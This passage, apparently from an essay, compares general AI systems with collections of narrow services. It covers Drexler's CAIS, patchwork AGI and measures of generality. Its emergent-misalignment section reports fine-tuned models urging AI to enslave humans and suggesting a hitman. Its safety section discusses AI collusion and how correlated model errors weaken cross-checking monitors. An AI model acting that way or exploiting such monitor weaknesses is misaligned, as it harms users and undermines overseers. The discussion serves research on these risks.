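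Results on programming contests in 2026 were similarly mixed. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron models trained on 22,000 contest problems. The training raised the smaller version's average single-attempt score on the 2025 IOI problems from 21.7% to 48.5%. That version uses 3 billion parameters per token, yet it scored slightly above a general Nemotron model that uses 55 billion (45.5%). The best general model in the comparison, GLM-5.2, scored 66.0%.

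The small specialist was trained on 1.2 million worked solutions by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which outscored it on the same problems with 55.3%. A larger specialist trained on solutions from GLM-5.2 reached 59.4%, also below its teacher. On a different benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, the small specialist narrowly beat its teacher, 71.6% to 69.5%. Much of the specialist's skill therefore came from a generalist, even where the specialist was the better buy.

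Ficek and colleagues then ran their system on the 2026 IOI problems, unofficially but under contest conditions, and it scored 535.4 out of 600. The best human contestant scored 498.27. They had adapted the system's solving procedure to this contest. Five later runs with their standard procedure averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495 to 546, so the adaptation may have added very little. The model used in every run had been specially trained for programming contests.

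Recent comparisons in the sciences favour generalists, but the generalists tend to be bigger. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares a very large scientific model with Biology-Instruction, a biology specialist trained on the same underlying biological data. The general model scored 78.14 on a protein fluorescence test and the specialist scored 2.57. On predicting enzyme function, they scored 72.70 and 19.79. The developers had rewritten the data in more fluent language for the general model, and they attribute its advantage to its size as well as its broader reasoning. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tests models on visual evidence from experiments, found an average accuracy of 37.3% for 24 general models and 25.0% for four science specialists. It did not separate the effect of specialising from those of size and training.

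Specialist models still beat general ones at some work with tables of data, such as spreadsheets and medical records. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) tested general models on predicting an outcome, filling in missing entries and generating realistic artificial records. The best generalists were strong at prediction and at filling in missing numbers, even without training on the particular table. But a fixed set of three specialists beat every generalist on numerical fidelity when each contestant was scored by its worst task. This is close to a direct comparison between one system and many, although the scoring suits a team of specialists, which can assign its best member to each task.

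### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that however an agent is built, it must contain a predictive model of its environment if it can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals. As *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, people use "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators. In the theorem it means a table that gives, for each state of the environment and each action, the probability of each possible next state.

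The theorem describes an agent by two numbers. The depth *n* is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in one goal. The failure rate δ is how far the agent may fall short of a perfect agent. If δ = 0.2, it must reach every goal up to depth *n* at least 80% as often as a perfect agent would. The proof recovers the table from what the agent does when given choices.

Suppose pushing a certain door opens it 70% of the time. The agent gets a goal that it can meet in either of two ways, by having the door open at most *r* times in 100 pushes or by having it open more than *r* times, and its first move commits it to one of them. When *r* is 20, a competent agent commits to "more than". When *r* is 90, it commits to "at most". The value at which it switches is close to 70, and this reveals the probability although nobody has looked inside the agent. If *P* is the true probability, the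 error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, a perfect agent with a depth of 101 gives an estimate within 0.07. An agent that reaches its goals only half as often as a perfect one, but has a depth of 10,001, gives an estimate within 0.01. An agent that plans far ahead must therefore have learned the environment accurately, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities.

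The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that every state can be reached from every other, that the transition probabilities are fixed, and that the agent can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement that the agent see the whole state and extends the result to less general agents. The original experiments used an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still shrank with depth at about the predicted rate.

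The theorem applies to any rule that turns a goal and a history into an action, including a collection of specialist programs with one for each goal. If the collection reached all the goals, the same questions would recover the same table of probabilities from it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that one general agent has something such a collection lacks. The two differ in how much they would have to store. With 20 states and 5 actions there are 100 combinations of state and action, and so 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, ordered lists of ten sub-goals. Storing a program for each list is infeasible, while the full table has 2,000 entries. A system that stores the table once and plans from it can handle goals that nobody listed in advance.

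The theorem proves that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. It also covers new goals only in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge, including what causes what. System B would also need some of this extra knowledge if its unfamiliar tasks came from unfamiliar settings.

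### When conduct transfers along with skill

A network can carry harmful behavior as well as skills from one task to another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations unrelated to programming, it also said that AI should enslave humans and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with her husband. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

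The same insecure code did not cause similar misalignment when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model had learned something about the intentions behind the answers, and that this affected its answers across tasks. They got a related result by training a model on number sequences from another model that had been instructed to be evil. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model trained on a misaligned model's number sequences could still become misaligned after numbers with bad associations, such as 666, were removed.

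Later work disagrees about how widely models share such a disposition. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for it in one model before any harmful training. In each of four unrelated subjects, Nadaf compared the model's internal activity when its instructions described the speaker as reckless and when they described the speaker as careful. The resulting patterns overlapped across subjects 657 times as much as random ones would. Blocking the shared pattern throughout harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases. This is strong evidence of a shared cause in that model, although the blocking also stopped it from learning the narrow behaviour.

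In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that a trained model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the question was from the training data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting harmful advice as code, or insecure code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average. The internal direction behind misalignment was similar between models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on bad financial advice, but nearly unrelated between models trained on bad medical advice and models trained on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to minor features of the data. A few good examples seemed to remove a model's misalignment almost at once, but this was largely due to a difference in the length of the answers. Misalignment therefore does spread between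 tasks, but unevenly, and the format of the training data can matter as much as its subject.

It is also partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on bad advice in one subject and measured unsafe answers in others. If *p* is the share of unsafe answers in the trained subject and *q* the share in another, they found roughly

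Φ⁻¹(*q*) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and α and β depend on the pair of subjects. Much the same line fitted models from different families. Ordinary training settings mostly moved a model along the line, so they reduced the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the first place.

Restricting training to certain layers of the network changed the slope, β. For medical advice spreading to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. If unsafe medical answers rose from 50% to 84%, unsafe do-it-yourself answers that started at 10% would rise to about 26% with the first slope and about 18% with the second. Excessive flattery, however, spread to other subjects almost completely whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues trained.

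When each task has its own program, a fault in one does not spread to the others. Training the cabinet's draughts program on bad examples makes it worse at draughts but does not affect the other 99 games. On security, El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that engineers can test a specialised module by itself and give it only the access it needs, which limits the damage if it fails. But sharing within a single system can also spread improvements, which is useful to a developer who wants a model to be honest in every subject without having to teach it honesty in each one.

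### When a specialist is cheaper

If System B's advantage is that it reuses what it learns, it should cost less than a set of narrow systems. But *Is Generality Just a Bag of Capabilities?* notes that large general models are expensive to train and run, and questions whether anyone has shown them to be cheaper.

For a single task, the comparison is simple once a general model exists. A specialist is worth building if

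*N* × (*g* − *s*) > *F*

where *N* is the number of times the task will come up, *g* and *s* are the costs of one use of the general and the specialised system, and *F* is the cost of building and maintaining the specialist. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the specialist costs $200,000 and each use costs a tenth of a cent instead of one cent. It pays for itself after about 22 million uses. A bank that sorts millions of messages a week should build one, and a law firm with a few thousand contracts a year should not. This assumes equal quality. A mistake that costs ten dollars to put right easily outweighs a saving of a cent.

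The saving per use can be large. Ficek and colleagues' small contest specialist used about one-eighteenth as many parameters per token as the general Nemotron model it narrowly beat, so it needed far less computation per token. *DBES* (2026), a study of specialisation inside large models, lists faster and cheaper operation among the benefits of specialised models, along with easier compliance with an industry's rules on security and auditing. According to the study, developers commonly start with a powerful general model and specialise it for the job. This keeps *F* low, but only because someone has already paid for the general model. For a whole economy, the fair comparison is therefore between a general model alone and a general model with specialists built on it.

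Economists have long made a similar argument about human work. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into eighteen operations raised output, and his warning that the size of the market limits how far the division can go. In the formula, the size of the market is *N*. The same limit applies to software, although some of Smith's reasons for dividing work don't, since a language model loses little time switching between tasks. Building a specialist for a task that comes up ten times a year isn't worth the money unless it costs almost nothing, as it might in Eric Drexler's services model, where automated development supplies narrow systems on demand. Until specialists are that cheap to build, rare and unforeseen tasks will mostly go to general systems, even where a specialist would do them better.

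## Joining many narrow systems into one broad service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) makes the fullest case that a collection of narrow systems could do everything people want from a general one. He called the collection comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. He was arguing against the view, then common among safety researchers, that powerful AI would arrive as a single agent with its own goals. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of steadily improving services.

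In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, the safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) defines a service as an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. This definition limits a service's task but not the knowledge it can draw on. A superhuman translator would count as a service even though good translation draws on history, engineering and science.

### From a task to a service

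Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor. A service that translates any text is a larger tile than one that translates only weather reports. The gaps between tiles are tasks that no service can yet do.

A system made of many narrow services has to find the right one for each task. Drexler suggests a method that neural networks already use for many other purposes. A network turns the task description into a list of numbers, called a vector, and compares it with vectors that represent the services. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is calculated by scaling both vectors to length 1, multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. A total near 1 means a close match, and a total near 0 means little relation between the task and the service.

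Suppose each vector has only two entries, one for language and one for vision. A request to translate a photographed menu might be (0.6, 0.8). A text translator at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and an object labeller at (0, 1) scores 0.8. A service that reads foreign street signs, at (0.8, 0.6), scores 0.96, so it receives the request. Real vectors have tens to thousands of entries, so they can also represent details such as how long the user can wait and how much a mistake would matter. Searching a large catalogue was already practical when Drexler wrote. He cites an algorithm that finds the hundred nearest vectors among more than ten million in milliseconds.

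If no existing service covers the task, a second layer of services builds a new one, for example by training a network on examples of the task. This layer covers a much wider range of tasks, but handling a task for the first time is slow and expensive. Drexler adds a third layer that does AI research, searching for better network designs, training methods and data. When an existing service nearly fits the task, the second layer can retrain it instead of starting from scratch. The collection therefore avoids the main weakness of System A from the previous section, whose thousand skills gave a program-builder nothing to work from.

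Drexler concludes that such a collection "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence". It can acquire and use an open-ended range of skills, including engineering design, scientific research and long-term planning. It need not be a single agent or have a goal of its own, and its parts can compete for work and find faults in each other's results.

Drexler's evidence comes largely from human organisations. A chemical company employs chemists, accountants and engineers, who learned their subjects separately because the subjects depend little on one another. The manager who coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. Drexler thought that a single AI doing all this work would need the same divisions, hidden inside it. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge.

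### Twenty skills and their combinations

Many tasks require several skills at once. Suppose a collection has one specialist for each of twenty skills. Those skills form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs and 20 × 19 × 18 / 6 = 1,140 triples. Each specialist covers only its own skill, so something else must handle the 1,330 combinations.

The part that joins the systems can often be very simple. To produce an English transcript of a French podcast, a coordinator sends the recording to a transcriber and the result to a translator. Translating a contract is harder to split between systems. German law distinguishes *Eigentum* (ownership) from *Besitz* (possession), but people often mix the words up in conversation. A translation service that lacks legal knowledge may translate both as "property", and a legal service that receives only the English text cannot tell that the distinction has been lost.

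If one combination in ten is like the contract, the collection needs 133 more specialists, each with two or three skills. Doubling the number of skills to forty would give 780 pairs and 9,880 triples, so the collection would need 1,066 extra specialists, about eight times as many. A single system with all the skills may still be bad at combining them, but it does not have to condense what it knows to pass it to another system.

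In *Comments on CAIS*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) says he thinks many complex tasks are hard to split among separate services. His example is writing the essay itself. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He could not see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He adds that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, he thinks unifying those services is probably more efficient, especially if the unified system can pick up new tasks as fast as people do.

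Ngo also doubted that the coordinator could stay narrow. Combining services to do something new takes a broad understanding of the world, and carrying out a complex plan requires monitoring it for a long time. A coordinator that could do both for any task would look a lot like the general agent that the collection was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo expected Drexler to answer that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services. In that case, he thought, their disagreement was about how well such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

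Drexler has a good reply to the arithmetic, which is that most of the 1,330 combinations never come up. He expects few direct links between, say, organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning, and thinks this reflects the tasks themselves rather than the limits of human minds. He also says that services could exchange vectors that no person can read, as well as plain text, and that developers could train services together if they often work together. In an exchange that Shah posted, Drexler says that single agents seem better integrated only because people can't see their mechanism. He thinks whatever joins the skills inside an agent should be able to join services too.

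Shah was not persuaded that the links are sparse. Academics who work in two fields often carry ideas from one to the other, and he suspects that human limits keep them from doing so more often. A commenter on his summary proposed testing this by training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing whether training strengthens the connections. The closest existing evidence is the previous section's comparisons of generalists with specialists, and their results are mixed.

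By this stage the two positions are close, because services that train together and exchange unreadable vectors differ very little from the parts of one large network. Shah still objects that such services would lose the transparency that made separate services attractive.

### Training, costs and "lumps"

Shah expected a single system to win mainly because of the record of end-to-end training, in which one error signal adjusts the whole system from raw input to final output. In a modular design, engineers instead build each stage separately. The switch to end-to-end training had brought large gains in computer vision and language processing, and Shah saw the same pattern starting in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured systems need less computing power, and a unified system to overtake them at most tasks later. Drexler answered that a broad set of tasks has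 no single input and output for such training to connect. For example, translating a letter and designing a molecule start from different inputs and are judged by different standards.

The economist Robin Hanson sides with Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), which compares AI services with companies. A "lump" is a set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split among several suppliers. Economists who study whether firms should make or buy things generally find limits to firm size, although Marx and Engels expected capitalism to produce a few enormous firms. A firm tends to do better by making a thing itself when the work requires close coordination with its central decisions, or when a contract with an outsider is hard to write. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Hanson accuses Shah and Ngo of assuming that this history does not apply to AI. He argues that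 even the best machine learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader ones will need more.

Hanson's comparison can also support the other side. Economists would expect a firm to keep work like the contract translation in-house. Training a large model also has an enormous fixed cost, which a firm can spread over every later use. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (Barnett, 2023) illustrates this with invented figures. If automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, ten tasks cost $10 trillion. If a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but all ten cost only $1.009 trillion. Barnett calls this one big lump, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. He still expects companies to specialise many models after training, since a smaller model costs less to run.

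Drexler's mistake was partly due to timing, since his report came out a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model. Predicting the next word gave developers a single training objective that covers translation, programming and much else. Drexler had said that a broad set of tasks could not have an objective much like this.

In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services and had not foreseen anything like language models. He thought they had significantly weakened, but not defeated, his argument that a general agent must be more complex than a collection of services. He also thought his account of how people would organise AI had held up well. Developers give one general model narrow roles through further training and written instructions, so generality makes specialising easier. He now thought stable patterns of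 delegation described current practice better than a flat floor of tiles did. He still opens *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later synthesis of his work, by calling intelligence "a resource, not an entity".

This is a reasonable defence of services as a way of using AI, but it concedes a lot. A model trained on a large part of the written record and then instructed to translate is not narrow in the way that a system built for translation is. Only its current job is narrow, and another user can give it a different job a minute later.

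### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's services are products that people design and maintain. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider a version that nobody plans. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills and tools, though no single agent can do everything that people routinely do.

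In one example, four agents might write a financial report together. Agent A receives the request and sends agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code on these figures to find trends, and agent A combines the results into a summary. The group can do financial analysis even though no single member can. A single strong agent of 2026 can search, read documents and run code by itself, so the example is more useful for explaining how agents can combine their skills than as evidence that such work needs a group.

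The economic reason for a patchwork is stronger. A frontier model is too expensive for most routine work, so businesses often buy a cheaper one that is good enough. Agents can also become specialists without special training, because developers surround a model with software, often called scaffolding, that sets which steps it follows and which tools it uses. Scaffolding that helps with tax returns may hinder the model on other tasks. Shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easy for one agent to find another and hand it work.

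Tomašev and colleagues think a loose network could become a patchwork AGI gradually, as skills accumulate, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better coordinator. It might even happen without a central coordinator, with agents borrowing or buying skills from each other. The network could also include people. If it sets the objectives and hires humans only for narrow expert or physical jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still call it a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

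A network of narrow AI agents has no launch date, so it would be difficult to tell when it had become general. One proposed sign is that groups of agents routinely solve tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. Another is that stable clusters of agents exchange a lot of information.

The proposed sign excludes the cabinet of board-game programs, because for each game the cabinet plays, one of its programs can play it alone. In the collection of twenty specialists, only the 1,330 combinations would count. This seems the right place to look for something that a collection has and its members lack, but the members must be tested fairly. If a group has ten times the computing time of the lone agent it is compared with, its success may come from the extra time.

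### What counts as one system

In a formal sense, every collection of systems is already one system. Adding a dispatcher that reads each input and starts the right specialist turns the twenty specialists into a single program with one input and one output. If a single neural network gives the same outputs as this program on every task the specialists cover, the two will score the same on any test made up only of those tasks.

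To find a difference, a tester has to go beyond the list or interfere with the system. Testing unfamiliar combinations of skills may reveal one, and so may retraining one skill and checking whether the others change, as they would in a network with shared parameters. These tests can disagree, because a collection with an excellent coordinator could pass the first while its specialists remain entirely separate.

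Several present-day AI designs fall between a collection of separate narrow systems and a fully shared network. One is the mixture of experts, which divides the work inside a single model. Drexler describes a translation network from 2017 in which a managing component sent pieces of each sentence to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. Nobody assigned the experts subjects, but they came to specialise in odd aspects of grammar and meaning as they trained together with the managing component. People readily call this one model, although it contains thousands of specialised networks and a component that routes work to them.

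A router makes a similar choice between models that could each work alone. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that picked between them, and OpenAI called the combination a "unified system". Tools make the boundary between one system and several even less clear. For example, a language model may choose where a robot should go while a separately trained controller makes it walk there, and neither could do the whole task alone. The agents in a team may be copies of one model, with the same parameters but different instructions and access to different parts of the work.

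In 2023, commenters on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argued about how to count such copies. One held that all the running copies of GPT-4 were much closer to a single entity than to Drexler's ecosystem, because they had the same memories from training, received the same updates and mostly shared the same values. Barnett replied that the copies did not coordinate towards any long-term goal, and that a user's instructions could change what they seemed to value. He added that human assistants are also very general, yet human work is still divided among specialists. The two were partly answering different questions, since there may be only one separate mind to worry about even if there are millions of separate workers.

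The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-running question about when the first general AI system will appear. To qualify, a single unified system must pass tests of conversation, broad knowledge, programming and the physical assembly of a model car. Metaculus defines "unified" as integrated enough that the system can, for example, explain its reasoning on a question or report its progress while it builds the car. This requirement is meant to exclude a set of subsystems cobbled together for the separate tests.

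The condition rules out the crudest bundles, since a car-building program with no connection to a language program can't report anything. But a developer could add a program that reads the other programs' logs and describes them in fluent English, and the bundle would then pass even though no skill had improved another. A well-integrated system could also fail, much as many people who ride a bicycle can't explain how they balance. The condition tests whether information flows between the parts, which matters for the contract translation, but not whether they learned together.

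Drawing the boundary around one model also affects which results count as that model's. Speaking about GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA said that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that he personally thought "we're there". Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof, and the company then used Astra to formalise and verify it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (September 10, 2026), written while the proof was still subject to independent scrutiny, warned that capabilities demonstrated across several systems are not necessarily capabilities of Astra.

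That is correct if the claim is about Astra. If it is about what OpenAI can do with all its models together, both contributions count, and those of the people who set up the work might too. The same problem arises with the software around a single model. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with a standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Anyone claiming generality therefore needs to say which models, tools, memory and human help the claim includes.

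### Shared faults and failures of coordination

Whether a system's parts can fail independently matters a great deal for safety. In a single model, a bad disposition can spread from one task to unrelated ones, as in emergent misalignment, and every copy of the model will have it. Barnett points out that a collection of services has the same weakness if they are all built on a few base models, because a problem in a base model may carry over to products throughout the economy. He thinks this is roughly offset because a few central developers are easier to control, but he measures neither effect.

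Separate services should be easier to check. Shah explains that if services communicate only through defined channels, people can inspect what information each one receives, even when they can't see how it works inside. Drexler argues that collusion among AI systems is easy to disrupt. He proposes using systems with different knowledge and roles, rewarding some for finding flaws in the others' work, and keeping them from remembering earlier encounters. A commenter on *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* similarly recommends having one developer's model check the work of another's.

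All this depends on the checkers missing different faults. Suppose three models each miss 10% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. But if all three miss the same four faults in every hundred, the combined miss rate is at least 4%, forty times as high, even though each model alone still misses only 10%.

Models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture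 had more errors in common. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures were different.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A misleading question will draw many models to the same wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key makes good models look wrong together. But in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) corrected for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy and also found that mistakes grew more similar as models became more capable. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both studies predate the models of 2026. Unless the trend has reversed, using models from different companies to check one another gives less protection against mistakes than the number of companies suggests.

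A collection can also fail even when every part does its job, which a single model mostly avoids. In the case of the translated contract, the translation service produced fluent English, the legal service reviewed the English competently, and the client still signed away something they had meant to keep. Testing each service alone would not have caught this, and it is hard to say which was at fault. Tomašev and colleagues call this difficulty of assigning responsibility the "problem of many hands", and warn that groups of agents may also collude, or harm people in ways that nobody could predict from the individual agents.

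As a remedy, Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade services in a controlled market, cut off from the open internet and from real financial systems. People would approve important outputs before they took effect. Safety training for each agent, monitoring of the network and outside regulation would add further layers of defence. Tomašev and colleagues note that such layers protect well only if their failures are largely uncorrelated. Correlated failures will be hard to avoid if the agents and the systems that monitor them come from the same few base models.

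## How the choice of tasks decides the score

Deciding what counts as one task is as hard as deciding what counts as one system. Suppose a social media company uses a language model to translate its users' messages. El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask whether the model's use case is "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction", all of which describe the same work. "Social media" covers so many activities that the model looks very broad, but by that standard encryption software looks even broader, because almost every online service uses it. "Next-token prediction" is a single task, so the model's breadth is one. "Translation" could also be one task, or 9,900 tasks for a hundred languages if each direction between two languages counts separately.

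El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to do, using the list of functions it offers to other software. By this count, a large company that sells one service is specialised, even though it also does its own accounting, sales and hiring. The rule excludes internal steps, but whoever writes the list decides how broad each task is. A developer could split one "translate" function into separate functions for letters, menus and contracts, tripling the count without improving the system. A chat model may have only one function, which accepts any request. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is not fully rigorous, because some functions are more general than others.

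A list of tasks copied from job descriptions will miss part of each job. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite studies of labour in which workers and managers always did more than their instructions prescribed, and people often cannot state the rules they follow.

### Dividing a task changes its weight

Suppose System X scores 0.9 on writing, 0.9 on coding and 0.2 on physical control, and System Y scores 0.6 on each. With equal weights, X averages 0.67 and Y averages 0.60. If physical control counts double, X drops to 0.55, below Y's unchanged 0.60. Splitting physical control into walking and handling objects has the same effect if X scores 0.2 on both, because two of the four tasks are now control tasks. Test designers who divide one kind of work into more tasks therefore give it more weight, even if they never thought about weights.

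If writing and coding have equal weights, X leads as long as control has less than three-sevenths (about 43%) of the total weight. One system leads under every weighting only if it is at least as good as the others on every task. A system that scored 0.95, 0.95 and 0.7 would beat both X and Y under any weighting.

The choice of tasks and weights sometimes matters a lot and sometimes hardly at all. *BankerToolBench* (2026) grades AI agents on investment banking work, using criteria and weights that experienced bankers agreed on. When its developers tried other weights, including tripling the weight of one category at a time, GPT-5.4 always stayed first and no model moved by more than one place. By contrast, *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), which averages results over a range of benchmarks, warns that the order of the systems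 "depends heavily on the choice of datasets". Weights probably matter less in the banking benchmark because its criteria all judge similar work, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. This is probably less true of tasks that have less in common, such as writing and physical control.

Averaging also relies on the same score meaning the same thing on every task. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be enough for telling iris species apart, but someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would want at least 99%. If Y's 0.6 on physical control means it drops four plates in ten, its lead over X doesn't make it useful to a restaurant.

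*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines an agent's generality as its expected performance on tasks drawn from a stated distribution, within stated limits on computing power, time and other resources. The distribution gives each task a probability, which acts as its weight, so an agent's generality depends on the weights by definition. Majumdar argues that without a distribution, a claim that a system is general is undefined rather than false.

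Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from qualifying as an AGI. This is a bigger problem for yes-or-no verdicts than for scores. If every task score lies between 0 and 1, moving 1% of the weight to other tasks changes the average by at most 0.01, which can change the verdict only for a system close to the pass mark. A small change can lower the average a lot only if it alters many tasks slightly, as when rewording familiar questions makes a system get them wrong.

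### Universal intelligence

One way to avoid choosing tasks is to include all of them. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn this into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent responds with an action. Chess fits this scheme, with the board as the observation and a reward for winning, and so does almost any other task. The agent's universal intelligence is

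Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is π's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ on a fixed computer, called the reference machine.

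Each extra bit in an environment's program halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. An agent whose expected reward is 0.8 in the first and a perfect 1 in the second adds about 0.00078 to its score from the first and less than 0.000001 from the second.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 for the fifth. If simple environments carry more weight, agents that look for simple patterns do better on average.

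A narrow system scores very low on this measure. Deep Blue would get a high reward in chess, but chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight, and the machine would do badly almost everywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude learner that keeps a table of its actions and the rewards that followed would score higher. The cabinet of a hundred board-game programs would score low for the same reason as Deep Blue. But the score depends only on behaviour. An enormous table of stored answers would score as high as a compact program that behaved the same way, so being one system instead of many does not in itself raise the score.

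Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because confirming that a program is the shortest for an environment requires ruling out every shorter one. Some of those keep running, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually produce the right output. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. An earlier test, the C-Test, used such a measure to grade puzzles like "a, d, g, j, …" by complexity, and researchers have given it to people. *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues, 2021) avoids K by scoring systems on a set of real-world tasks, which someone has to choose.

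*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the formula is biased towards agents that do well in simple environments. It argues that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but that the score depends almost entirely on the rest.

#### The reference machine

Which environments count as simple depends on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. Legg and Hutter expected this number to be small for reasonable machines, but even 30 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a billion.

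*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example in which an agent's first action almost entirely determines its score. In one environment, starting with left brings the highest possible reward for ever, and starting with right brings none. One can choose the reference machine so that this environment carries 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that starts with left then scores above 0.999, and any agent that starts with right scores below 0.001, regardless of how either performs in every other environment.

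Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to prove that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can get as close as one likes to the top score if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, can come close to the lowest score on another. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

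Rejecting such machines as contrived would require a rule for picking out the natural ones, and nobody has found one, though Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. One attempt ranked machines by how easily they imitate one another and looked for a stable set of probabilities, but none exists. Another idea is to accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The measure therefore replaces the choice of tasks with a choice of machine, which is no easier to defend.

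### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

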